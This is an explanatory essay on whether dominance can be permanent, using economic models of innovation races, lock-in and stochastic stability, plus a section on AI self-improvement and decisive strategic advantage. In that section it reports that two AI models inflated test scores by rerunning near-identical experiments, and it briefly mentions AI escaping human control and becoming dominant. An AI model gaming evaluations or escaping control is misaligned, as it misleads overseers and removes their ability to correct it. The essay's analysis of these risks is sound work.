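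Now suppose that a two-step lead has a 1% chance per decade of shrinking to one step, perhaps because the follower copies something. The follower will then draw level eventually, with probability one. Starting from a two-step lead, this takes about 1,400 years on average at 10% interest and 2,900 years at 1%. The average never rises much above 3,000 years, however close to zero the interest rate gets. The leader slips back about once every 1,000 years and, at best, recovers two times in three, so on average it loses its lead at about the third slip. The firms still spend most of their time two steps apart (over 99% of it at 1% interest), but the two-step lead is now metastable instead of absorbing.

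In their full model, Liu and colleagues drop the assumption that any lead is permanent. The ladder has no top, and technology constantly leaks from leader to follower, so the follower sometimes catches up a step without investing. When the gap is small, both firms invest. Beyond a certain gap, the follower stops investing, but the leader continues in order to build a buffer against being caught. Once the buffer is large enough, the leader stops too.

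As the interest rate falls, the leader becomes more patient and builds a larger buffer. If the leader can advance twice as fast as the leak pulls it back, each extra step of buffer roughly doubles the time before the follower becomes a threat again. Liu and colleagues prove that the expected time until the follower catches up grows without limit as the interest rate approaches zero. My three-state variation capped that time at about 3,000 years only because the leader could never get more than two steps ahead.

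Leadership in this limit is "endogenously permanent", meaning that its permanence results from the firms' own choices. But at any interest rate above zero, every leader is eventually caught.

The relevant interest rate is the interest rate minus the economy's growth rate. Liu and colleagues put it at 3.6% for the United States in 1984–2000 and 0.3% in 2001–2016. Their model reproduces the fall in productivity growth and the rise in profits between the two periods, but they chose four parameters to match four numbers, so the close fit is only weak evidence for their explanation.

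In the model, taxing the leader's profits does little to make its position less secure when interest rates are very low, because a nearly permanent lead remains enormously valuable after tax. Making technology leak faster does make the leader less secure, but in the limit it matters only if the leak reaches followers who are very far behind.

All this depends on followers having to catch up one step at a time. Liu and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that most innovation is incremental and that the assumption explains why leaders do defensive research and buy up challengers. They accept that an economy could escape this trap if followers had the prospect of leapfrogging the leader with a radically new technology.

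### A laggard that rejects the winning idea

Dominance can also last because the lagging firm keeps rejecting ideas that would end that dominance. *Co-evolution of firms and consumers and the implications for market dominance* (Harrington and Chang, 2005) models two firms that serve a mainstream majority and a niche minority. Each firm keeps generating random ideas for changing its product and adopts those that would earn it more from the kinds of customer it already has. Customers occasionally try the other firm and switch if they prefer its product.

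A firm that starts with more mainstream customers tends to adopt ideas that suit them, which attracts more of them. The other firm drifts towards the niche. Sooner or later it will think of a product that could win over the mainstream, but it rejects the idea because its present customers would dislike it. Harrington and Chang prove that each firm's dominance is an absorbing state, although they never assume that a leader is safe. (Equal sharing is absorbing too, but small differences between the products can push the firms away from it for good.)

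This result depends on the laggard being short-sighted. If firms judged ideas by their long-run average profit, and mainstream customers were a large enough majority, both firms could settle on the ideal mainstream product and share the market. Dominance is also fairly mild in this model. If 60% of customers are mainstream and customers try the other firm 10% of the time, the dominant firm gets 58% of sales.

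Harrington and Chang then let the quality of the two products vary at random. Dominance can still be permanent if a quality advantage can never be large enough to outweigh the difference between a mainstream product and a niche one. Otherwise, the lead keeps changing hands. When 60% of customers are mainstream and the two customer types' ideal products are placed at 0 and 1, the long-run gap between the firms' products is 0.79 if customers experiment 10% of the time, 0.58 if they experiment 20% of the time, and 0.19 at 40%. More experimentation therefore makes it easier for a temporary quality advantage to unseat the leader.

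### Letting a third firm in

Most of these models leave out newcomers altogether:

| Model | Is a permanent lead assumed or derived? | Can a third firm enter? |
|---|---|---|
| Gilbert and Newbery; Reinganum's single race | Neither, because the model ends with one patent | No |
| Fudenberg and colleagues | The follower's exit is derived, but a firm that quits can't return | No |
| Hörner | Durable leadership is derived from the firms' investment | No |
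| Giovannetti | Derived if the elasticity of demand is below one; otherwise leapfrogging can continue forever | No |
| Liu and colleagues, three-state example | Assumed | No |
| Liu and colleagues, full model | Derived, but only in the limit of a zero interest rate | No |
| Harrington and Chang | Derived from how firms judge ideas | No |
| *Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* | Neither assumed nor ruled out | Yes, once one of two active firms has left |

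A newcomer could upset several of these results. In Harrington and Chang's model, for example, a firm with no customers yet would have no niche to protect, so it would have less reason to reject a mainstream product.

*Entry, Exit, and Technological Progress in Markov-Perfect Duopoly* shows what changes when firms can enter and leave the market. In each period with only one active firm, a new potential entrant gets one chance to join it. Entry has a cost that the firm can't recover, and this cost may be higher if the incumbent has better technology. The entrant starts with the worst technology, which then improves at random. Every active firm pays a running cost to stay in business, and a firm that leaves can never return.

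In such a model, a monopoly can be permanent if entry always costs more than a newcomer could hope to earn and the incumbent can always cover its running costs. But if entry is worth 40 to a newcomer and normally costs 50, with a 1% chance each year that the cost falls to 30, someone will eventually enter as long as the incumbent survives. Running costs can also force the incumbent out, even without a rival. If they vary at random with no upper limit, there is some chance in every period that they exceed anything the firm could hope to earn, so every firm eventually leaves.

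A newcomer must at least catch up with the leader's technology before it can outlast the leader, because the paper considers only equilibria in which a firm with better technology never leaves while a worse one stays. The paper makes this restriction partly because more profitable firms survive longer in the data. While two firms are active, no other firm can enter, so even a weak second firm protects the leader from further entry.

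The model also has a best possible technology, so rivals can match a leader who has reached it but can't pass it. Without that ceiling, the result would depend on how quickly each firm improves. If two firms stay in business and are equally likely to take each next step, the follower is certain to catch up eventually, just as the running score in a coin-tossing game always returns to zero. But if the leader has a 51% chance of taking each step, a lead of 100 steps gives it a 98% chance of never being caught, even though both firms go on innovating forever.

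## Whether an early lead in AI would keep growing

In the last example, the leader's chance of taking each next step stayed at 51%. Some people expect AI to be different because AI can do AI research, so whoever has the best AI would also improve it fastest. A lead of a few months could then grow into control of the world.

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the "dominance doctrine" and collect statements from its proponents. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks that if AI progress accelerated sharply, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". The AI company Anthropic told investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". The argument has four steps:

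1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. AI progress then becomes faster than exponential.
3. This widens the gap between the leader and its rivals.
4. The leader turns the gap into military or economic control.

### How much AI research AI can do

AI already speeds up AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI did 1% of Anthropic's research and development with no more than broad human oversight in March 2026, and 26% by August. By May, AI was writing over 80% of the company's approved code.

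Inventing new methods has proved harder to automate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. Each model could use 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both inflated their results by rerunning nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores.

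Epoch also tried newer models whose training data probably included the published method. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, partly rebuilt the method from memory but didn't match it, so implementing a known idea was also a bottleneck. Epoch tested only one method, so the 15% is a rough guide at best. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D" but that progress has been exceptionally fast. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* adds that most evaluations of AI agents as researchers use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

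Automating only part of a project limits how much faster it can go. If AI did 90% of a project instantly and the other 10% took as long as before, the project would finish ten times sooner, and a faster AI wouldn't shorten it further. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) applies this reasoning to AI research. Making AI cheaper to run is like hiring more researchers of the same ability, and eventually the tasks they can't do limit progress. Models that leave this out imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than one of the field's stars. Removing the bottleneck requires AI that can do more kinds of tasks.

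### Faster than exponential

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) works through the mathematics of AI that improves AI. The usual starting point is the equation dA/dt = kAᵖ, where A measures how good AI is. If p is 1, A grows exponentially, so its percentage growth rate stays the same. If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises. If p is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, and A reaches infinity in a finite time.

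The value of p depends on two opposing effects. Suppose AI does all the research and A is its efficiency, so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers a given set of chips can run. Doubling the researchers less than doubles progress because they duplicate one another's work. The extra researchers therefore multiply the growth rate by A^λ, where λ is at most 1. Ideas also get harder to find, which divides the growth rate by A^β, so p = 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, p is 1.2 and growth is faster than exponential.

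Chan and colleagues use a related number, the returns to research effort, which must also be above 1 for progress to accelerate. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If those values held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. The estimates are very uncertain, and several things could slow progress. AI researchers might need more computing power for experiments than they have, and training a leading model can take three months or more.

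Ord shows that even in theory, infinite capability is harder to reach than the equation suggests. AI improves in cycles, since each system has to be designed and trained before it can help with the next one. If every cycle takes at least a week, say, only a finite number fit into any given period, so capability stays finite however much each cycle adds, though it can still grow faster than exponentially.

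### Why the gap would widen

Suppose North starts at 1.1 and South at 1.0, with time measured in decades. Under exponential growth (dy/dt = y), both multiply by the same factor in any given period, so North stays exactly 10% ahead. The dominance doctrine, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, expects exponentially compounding progress in which any gap can only grow. If both sides grow exponentially at the same rate, the difference between them does grow, but the ratio stays the same.

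Now suppose dy/dt = y². Then 1/y falls at a constant rate of 1 per decade. It starts at 0.909 for North and 1 for South. After nine years, it has fallen to 0.009 for North and 0.1 for South, so y is 110 for North and 10 for South.

| Growth | North after nine years | South after nine years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower than exponential (dy/dt = √y) | 2.25 | 2.10 | 1.07 |
| Exponential (dy/dt = y) | 2.71 | 2.46 | 1.10 |
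| Faster than exponential (dy/dt = y²) | 110 | 10 | 11 |

If both sides follow the same equation, the ratio between them grows whenever being further along means a higher percentage growth rate. This is also true if progress comes in cycles of fixed length. If each cycle adds y² to y, North goes from 1.1 to 2.31, 7.65, 66 and 4,437, while South goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. The ratio of North to South rises from 1.1 to 2.5 after these four cycles, and to 36 after two more.

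In the continuous example, however, North's lead measured in time never grows. South takes 11 months to get from 1.0 to 1.1, then follows North's path 11 months behind, reaching 110 exactly 11 months after North does. The ratio grows so large only because 11 months of progress eventually makes an enormous difference. This is why Ord expects self-improving AI to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and so to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

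### What closes it again

A limit on growth closes the gap. Suppose growth in the example slows as y approaches 1,000, so that dy/dt = y²(1 − y/1000). North's advantage peaks at about 82 to 1 as North nears the limit. Eleven months later South nears the limit too, and the ratio returns almost to one. North is more than ten times ahead for only about 11 months.

South can also copy North. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower whose speed is *a* + *δG*, where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the gap and *δ* is the share of the gap that copying closes per unit of time. Copying helps most when the gap is wide, so if the leader stops, the follower slows down as it approaches and takes longer to catch up than its original delay. The paper uses a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about a year. In the simplest version of the model, a six-month lead takes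 a year to close if copying initially provides about 80% of the follower's speed, so a rival that seems to be keeping pace may be doing so mostly by copying the leader.

Copying at a fixed rate can stop a lead from growing indefinitely, even if the leader has a steady growth advantage. Suppose South's copying closes the percentage gap with North at a rate of 50% a year. If North grows 20 percentage points a year faster than South would without copying, North's lead settles at about 50%. If the two would grow at the same rate without copying, the lead disappears.

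The same copying can't keep the lead small when growth keeps accelerating. If copying is added to the example with dy/dt = y², North's lead shrinks from 10% to about 1% in the first seven years. By then, both sides are growing at about 50% a year, as fast as copying closes the gap, and after that the lead widens again. It is back to 10% after nine years. North is twice as far along as South when North reaches 1,100, and 11 times as far along when North reaches 11,000.

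| Growth | Ratio without copying | Ratio with copying at a fixed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, equal rates | Constant | Returns to one |
| Exponential, North faster by a fixed margin | Grows without limit | Settles at a fixed level |
| Faster than exponential | Grows without limit | May shrink at first, then grows without limit |
| Faster than exponential up to a shared limit | Grows, then returns to one | Returns to one |

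A rival that steals the leader's model can close most of the gap at once, though it still needs the skill to improve the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say in *Against racing to AGI* that AI companies generally reach only the second or third of five recognised levels of security, and would need the fifth to withstand the most determined attacks by well-resourced states. Rivals can also train their own models on the leader's outputs, which they can get by paying to use its AI.

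### Outgrowing the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that national economies could grow faster than exponentially once AI and robots can do all work, because a country could then spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output. The biggest economy would grow fastest and could eventually produce over 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

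Davidson considers four objections. The first is that countries that trade grow together. If the United States had 25% of the world economy, the other 75% could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to begin with. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the United States' share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise in the Industrial Revolution.

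Davidson isn't convinced by the objection that dependence on trade would hold back a leading country. No country makes everything it needs, and chips, for example, depend on suppliers in many countries. But if ending trade cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. If its economy doubled every year, it would recover within two years.

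Another worry is that one split would set a precedent for the next. If 51 of 100 equal factions could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. The factions might foresee this and never start. Davidson replies that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

Davidson takes copying much more seriously. American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. Their AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more there. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that made the US richer. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to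 stop its technology from spreading. A US-led alliance might withhold technology from authoritarian countries, or a small group might withhold it from others after seizing power.

Davidson thinks a single company is less likely to succeed. The world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that acquired $1 trillion of it would have to double its holdings every month for nine months to reach $512 trillion, and it might have only that long before another company matched its AI. Davidson originally thought such fast doubling was unlikely, but later added that rapid improvements in AI software made it more plausible.

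In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one commenter argues that copying would become much harder once AI did the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and no human spy could join a company staffed by AI. On this view, even a small country with a big enough head start could outgrow everyone else, unless others attacked it or cut off its trade. Staffing laboratories with AI would slow leaks, but others could still buy the country's robots and take them apart.

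### How big a lead is decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls an advantage that would let its holder completely dominate the world a "decisive strategic advantage". Proponents of the dominance doctrine expect advanced AI to provide one through new weapons, such as huge drone swarms, missile defences that make nuclear deterrence useless, or cyberattacks that prevent a country from retaliating. Aschenbrenner says that militaries without superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly everything) would soon be "hopelessly outclassed".

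Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that this compares the leader's future AI with its rivals' present AI. An actor with AI at level 30 might easily overpower one at level 1, but perhaps not one at level 29. Its rivals might have to be as far back as level 15. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and factories may not be able to build them as fast as AI can design them. In the example with a limit on growth, North would have to turn its tenfold lead into usable weapons within 11 months. A rival that saw this coming could also sabotage or bomb North's data centres first.

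A sudden acceleration could produce a gap as large as 15 levels. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the acceleration would also make people more likely to lose control of AI, and that a country that can't control its AI has no decisive advantage. This is a good reason for a government not to race, but a weaker reason to doubt that anyone will become dominant, since an AI system that escaped human control might become dominant itself.

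Assuming that a rival won't improve also makes racing look more profitable than it is. Suppose two equal firms divide a market in proportion to the quality of their technology, and each can double its quality in a year. A firm that assumes only it will improve expects its share to rise from a half to two-thirds, but if both firms double their quality, each still has half.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose research could cause a disaster that destroys both. The firms advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can't restart. The danger depends on whichever firm's technology is more advanced, and ends only when both have stopped. A firm that wrongly assumes its rival won't advance overestimates the profit from continuing, so it stops later than a monopolist would.

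If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, rational firms never go beyond the point where this mistaken firm would stop. At that point, continuing isn't worth the risk even against a rival that stands still. Either firm can therefore stop, knowing the other will see this and stop too.

This protection fails if the news arrives late, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first. Both may continue until disaster strikes if the delay is long enough or if each strongly suspects that the other will never stop. The model shows how two firms could race to disaster even though both would prefer to stop together. It can't show whether a lead would widen, because the firms in it advance at a fixed speed.

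### A lead that stops growing

None of these arguments shows that a dominant position would last. Davidson accepts that a country with 90% of world output would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and that others would then catch up. In his scenario, the leader could stay dominant by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that took the rest would keep an overwhelming share of resources even after its rivals matched its technology.

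That would make the lead permanent only if nobody ever took the resources away and the country that owned them never broke up. In the dominance doctrine, the leader would instead use its advantage to shut down every other AI programme by force. Amadori and colleagues point out that a state that won the race might still become unstable internally. Neither scenario includes an estimate of how likely the winner would be to lose its position in any given decade, and any claim that its dominance would last for millions of years depends on that number.

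## What small, recurring disturbances do to lock-in

In Arthur's model of competing technologies, the leader's risk of being displaced falls to exactly zero at the barrier, partly because no adopter ever picks the wrong technology by mistake. Real people make mistakes, try things out of curiosity, and sometimes act against their own interests. Even if such choices are very rare, they can make permanent dominance impossible.

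Suppose all 100 members of a group use technology A, and B can take over only if all of them try it in the same year. If each member independently has a 1% chance of trying B each year, the chance that B takes over in any given year is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. But that chance recurs every year, so the probability that B never takes over shrinks towards zero as the years pass. The same reasoning applies to any model with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities. If the system has any chance of leaving a state, it eventually will. Small, recurring disturbances can therefore turn a permanent ("absorbing") lock-in into a "metastable" one, which can last a very long time but eventually ends.

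Small, recurring disturbances are guaranteed to break lock-in eventually only if the number of possible states is finite. In Arthur's model it is infinite, because the market grows forever. If adopters make mistakes 1% of the time, they still add to the leader's lead 99 times out of 100. The chance that a locked-in lead ever falls five users below its present level is then about one in ten billion, so lock-in can still be permanent.

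The disturbances also have to continue. *Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) studies pricing algorithms that try random prices for a while and then stop experimenting. After that, a high price can become an absorbing state, because firms that never tried undercutting each other haven't learned that it is profitable.

### Channels competing for attention

Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca (2026), in *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks*, model the users of a platform such as YouTube, where several channels compete for attention. At each step, a user's attention to a channel is

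X = αS + βΠ + γq

Other people influence this user, and S is the share of them who engaged with the channel at the last step, for example by watching a video, weighted by each person's influence. Π is the channel's share of all engagement on the platform, and q is the channel's quality, between 0 and 1. The weights α, β and γ add up to one. X is the probability that the user engages with the channel at the next step. A user can engage with several channels at once.

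Suppose quality doesn't count, so γ is zero. If every user engages only with channel 1, S and Π are both 1 for that channel and 0 for its rivals, so everyone is certain to do the same at every later step. Ravazzi and colleagues prove that such monopolies are the only absorbing states, and that the market reaches one with probability 1 provided every user can influence every other, at least indirectly. Any channel that has at least one user at the start might win. A channel with no users can't gain its first one unless everybody stops watching every channel at the same moment.

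Suppose quality has a small effect on attention. If γ is 0.001 and the monopolist's quality is 0.5, each user's attention to the monopolist is 0.9995 instead of 1, and the rivals also get a tiny amount of attention. Any pattern of engagement can then follow any other in a single step. Ravazzi and colleagues prove that this makes the process ergodic, so no monopoly is permanent and the starting point eventually stops mattering.

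The proof gives only a loose, general upper bound on how long the market's starting point continues to affect it. For 20 users, three channels and a γ of 0.001, that bound is about 10¹⁸⁰ steps, but the actual time is far shorter. If the channels' qualities are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, as in one of the paper's simulations, a monopoly by the best channel stays perfect for about 50 steps on average, until one of the 20 users lapses or tries something else. With a γ of 0.01, it stays perfect for five or six steps.

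A single stray user rarely unseats the leader, though. A rival that has attracted one user in 20 goes on to win the whole market only a few percent of the time, so with a γ of 0.001 the leader changes once every few thousand steps. A rival attracts that first user at a rate proportional to its quality, and after that quality hardly matters. Over a long enough period, the three channels would therefore lead about 10%, 40% and 50% of the time, even though quality has almost no effect on who leads in the short run.

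Ravazzi and colleagues also prove that as γ approaches zero, the share of time the market spends in a monopoly approaches 100%. In their simulations with γ at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, smaller values concentrated more attention on a single channel, and for longer. A weak disturbance is therefore enough to prevent any one channel from dominating permanently, but the market still has a monopolist nearly all the time.

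The platform can shorten these reigns by making some recommendations regardless of popularity. If a fraction η of recommendations work this way, and every channel gets some of them, monopolies are no longer absorbing even when γ is zero. The chance of leaving a monopoly then grows in proportion to γ + η. In one simulation with 500 users, five channels and a γ of zero, a single channel came to dominate. When the platform shifted exposure from popular channels to the others, which here amounts to spreading 15% of recommendations evenly, all five stayed near 20% for all 1,500 steps.

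Ravazzi and colleagues compare the model with the weekly views of 21 French news channels on YouTube between June 2020 and July 2023. Most channels' average shares settled down over time, as they would in an ergodic process. But they would also settle down in a locked-in market, so this is weak evidence that YouTube isn't locked in. Two channels' shares kept drifting, possibly because their quality changed, which the model doesn't allow for.

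### Which convention prevails

In that model, one stray user can start a change of leader. Conventions are often harder to overturn, because anyone who abandons a convention alone is worse off. Several people have to deviate at the same time, and how many depends on the convention.

*Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Foster and Young, 1990) introduced a way to work out which state prevails in the long run. A state is stochastically stable if the system still spends a substantial share of its time there as disturbances become vanishingly rare. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) applied the idea to people who usually choose whatever works best given what others have been doing, but occasionally make mistakes. Young found that when mistakes are very rare, people typically follow a single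 convention almost all of the time.

The following example uses payoffs from Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*. Two standards, X and Y, are worth this much to you:

| | Your partner uses X | Your partner uses Y |
|---|---|---|
| You use X | 8 | 0 |
| You use Y | 4 | 6 |

In each round, everyone deals with everyone else, using whichever standard would have been best against the others' choices in the previous round. Everyone is better off if they all use X, but Y is safer and becomes the better choice when more than 40% of the others use it.

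In a group of eight, three people have to deviate at once to move everybody from X to Y, but it takes six to move them back. Suppose each person independently has a 0.1 chance of deviating in each round. Three particular people then all deviate in the same round with probability 0.1³, or once every 1,000 rounds on average. For six particular people, it happens once every million rounds. In general, if an escape needs *k* simultaneous deviations that each have probability *e*, the average wait is of order *e*⁻ᵏ rounds.

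The actual waits are shorter, because any three people will do and there are 56 ways to choose three people out of eight. They still differ enormously:

| Chance that a person deviates | Average wait to go from X to Y | Average wait to go from Y to X | Share of time on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26 rounds | 38,000 rounds | 99.9% |
| 1% | 19,000 rounds | 36 billion rounds | Practically 100% |

So Y is stochastically stable, even though everyone would be better off with X. Stochastic stability depends on how hard a convention is to disrupt, which may have little to do with how good it is.

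The table also shows a weakness of the theory. Rarer mistakes make its prediction sharper, but people who start with X then wait much longer for it to come true. Larger groups have the same problem. A group of 80 needs 32 simultaneous deviations to move from X to Y. If each person has a 10% chance of deviating in each round, the average wait is about 600 billion rounds, or 1.6 billion years at one round a day. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, concluded that history largely determines what people do in large populations where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.

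The outcome is different if people deal only with a few neighbours. Suppose the 80 people sit in a circle, and each deals only with the person on either side. One neighbour who uses Y is then enough to make Y the better choice. If two people sitting next to each other both deviate to Y, they keep each other on it and convert the people beside them, and Y spreads around the whole circle in about 40 rounds. In a bigger circle, such a pair would take no longer to appear. Montanari and Saberi, in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games*, similarly find that a better standard takes over slowly in well-connected networks and fast in poorly connected ones where links are mostly local. Lock-in to a bad standard may therefore last much longer when everyone deals directly with everyone else than when people deal only with their neighbours.

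### Who makes the mistakes

Bergin and Lipman object that the prediction depends on assuming that people make mistakes equally often whichever convention they follow. This is doubtful if mistakes stand for experiments. People who all use X already get the highest payoff available, so they have little reason to try anything else, while people stuck with Y might experiment in the hope of reaching X.

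Suppose that people in the group of eight deviate with probability *e* when most of them use Y, but only *e*³ when most use X. If *e* is 0.1, the average wait to move from X to Y rises from 26 rounds to about 18 million. The average wait to move from Y to X stays at about 38,000 rounds, so the group now spends 99.8% of its time on X. The prediction reverses whenever the exponent is above 2 in this group, and whenever it is above 1.5 in very large groups.

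In the limit where mistake rates approach zero, the prediction changes only if one rate shrinks faster than the other. If people using X always deviated a tenth as often as people using Y, Y would still prevail in that limit. But at rates that aren't tiny, even a constant ratio can matter a lot. With rates of 1% for X users and 10% for Y users, the group of eight would spend only about two-thirds of its time on Y.

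Bergin and Lipman prove much more generally that, with a suitable choice of small error rates, the model with mistakes will come as close as you like to any long-run outcome that is possible without mistakes, including any mixture of conventions. We therefore can't use the theory to predict which convention will prevail without an explanation of why people deviate and how often. Norman (2003), in *Step-by-Step Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, reports that several later models included such an explanation and recovered the original prediction under certain conditions.

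Lock-in still can't be permanent, because Bergin and Lipman assume that every error rate is above zero. But their result suggests that a dominant power could last much longer by making dissent rarer, without eliminating it. If toppling it takes six simultaneous deviations, making each one ten times less likely multiplies the expected wait by a million.

### Escaping in small steps

In the cases discussed so far, a challenger had to succeed all at once or return to where it began. Ellison (2000), in *Basins of Attraction, Long-Run Stochastic Stability...*, found that change happens faster if it can proceed in small steps between nearly stable states.

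Suppose again that toppling a leader takes six particular people deviating in the same round, each with a 10% chance of doing so, so the average wait is a million rounds. Now suppose three of them are enough to win a halfway position, such as control of one region. From there, three more deviations would topple the leader, and three would undo the gain. The challengers sometimes lose the region, but on average they topple the leader in about 3,000 rounds, because they no longer need all six deviations at once.

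A halfway position shortens the average wait more when it is harder to undo. Ellison's rule, as Norman explains it, is to count all the deviations on the route and subtract the number needed to dislodge the challengers from each halfway position. The route here has six deviations. Since it takes three to dislodge the challengers, the rule gives 6 − 3 = 3, and the wait is on the order of 10³ rounds. If a single deviation were enough, the rule would give 6 − 1 = 5, and the wait would be on the order of 10⁵ rounds.

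Norman shows that when error rates vary, the fastest route still goes through the halfway position, as long as that route is more probable than a direct jump. A leader that quickly reverses every small setback is therefore much safer than one that tolerates them, even if no single setback threatens its lead.

### Adopters who can't tell who is ahead

Disturbances can also prevent lock-in. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, simulated Arthur's model with 10,000 adopters and payoffs under which a lead of more than 60 users locks the market in. They then assumed that when the gap is less than 5% of the market, people can't tell which technology is ahead and follow their natural preference. Lock-in did not occur in nine runs out of ten.

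A lead of 60 users is 5% of a market of 1,200. In a larger market, nobody notices a lead that small, so a technology has to get lucky early. Otherwise, random leads keep shrinking as a percentage of the market, and the two technologies share it about equally. The results were similar when people stuck to their natural preference unless switching would make them at least 5% better off.

Neither kind of hesitation helps the trailing technology much once the gap is large, because everyone can see it and gains a lot by joining the majority. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar also tested a breakthrough that arrived after A had captured two-thirds of the market. Making B's own qualities ten times more attractive, and A's ten times less, never reversed the lock-in. Changing both by a further factor of ten did reverse it, though the two technologies sometimes ended up sharing the market instead when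 it was large.

A big enough change in how much each technology gained from its users could flip the market from one lock-in to the other, as in Dolfsma and Leydesdorff's simulations. But if people couldn't perceive small gaps between the technologies, the market could stop halfway, because nobody could tell which one was ahead as the shares passed through 50%. These results come from about ten runs for each set of assumptions, so they are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

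### When "not permanent" makes no difference

How much a leader's eventual fall matters depends on how long the expected wait is compared with the period you care about. If a convention lasts 1.6 billion years on average and its risk of ending is constant, it has about a 0.06% chance of ending in the next million years. It is effectively permanent over that period, but it would almost certainly end within a trillion years.

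But these enormous waits depend on numbers that nobody knows precisely. In the group of 80, the average wait to get from X to Y is 1.6 billion years if each person has a 10% chance of deviating each day, and 84 years if the chance is 20%.

The calculations also assume that people deviate independently. A war, a financial crash or a scandal can make everybody reconsider on the same day, and then it hardly matters how many people have to deviate at once. If an event that severe has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, the convention will last at most 10,000 years on average, even if independent mistakes would take 1.6 billion years to end it.

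## When the risk of being displaced falls over time

Dominance will eventually end if its yearly chance of ending stays above some minimum, as it does when a shock severe enough to end it has a fixed probability each year. But dominance can last forever if that chance keeps shrinking. The common argument that permanent dominance is impossible because anything with some chance of ending each year must eventually end therefore does not always hold.

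### Adding up the risks

To last forever, a leader has to survive this decade, then the next, and so on without end. Its chance of doing so is the product of its chances of surviving each decade, given that it survived all the earlier ones. If r₁ is its risk of falling in the first decade, r₂ its risk in the second, and so on, its chance of lasting forever is

P = (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)…

An infinite product of numbers below one can still be above zero. As long as no single risk is 100%, P is above zero exactly when the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … is finite.

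To see why, suppose the sum is finite. Then from some decade onwards, the remaining risks add up to less than a half. The chance of falling in any of those decades is at most their sum, so a leader that gets that far has a better than even chance of lasting forever, and it has some chance of getting that far. Now suppose the sum is infinite. Since 1 − r is at most e⁻ʳ, the chance of surviving this far is at most e⁻ˢ, where S is the sum of the risks so far. As S grows without limit, that chance shrinks to zero.

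*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the continuous version of this rule to study whether civilisation will destroy itself with its technology. If risk varies smoothly, the chance of lasting forever is exactly e⁻ˢ, where S is now the total risk over all time. That chance is 37% when S is 1 and 14% when S is 2.

Here are three leaders that each have a 1% risk of falling in their first decade:

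| Chance of surviving for | Risk stays at 1% | Risk falls as 1/t (1%, 0.5%, 0.33%, …) | Risk falls as 1/t² (1%, 0.25%, 0.11%, …) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 37% | 95% | 98% |
| 1 million years | Practically 0% | 89% | 98% |
| 1 billion years | Practically 0% | 83% | 98% |
| 1 trillion years | Practically 0% | 77% | 98% |
| Forever | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The middle leader is certain to fall eventually, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But the sum grows so slowly that the leader has an even chance of lasting at least about 7 × 10³⁰ years. Its average reign is infinite, even though every possible reign ends, because extremely long reigns are likely enough to raise the average without limit.

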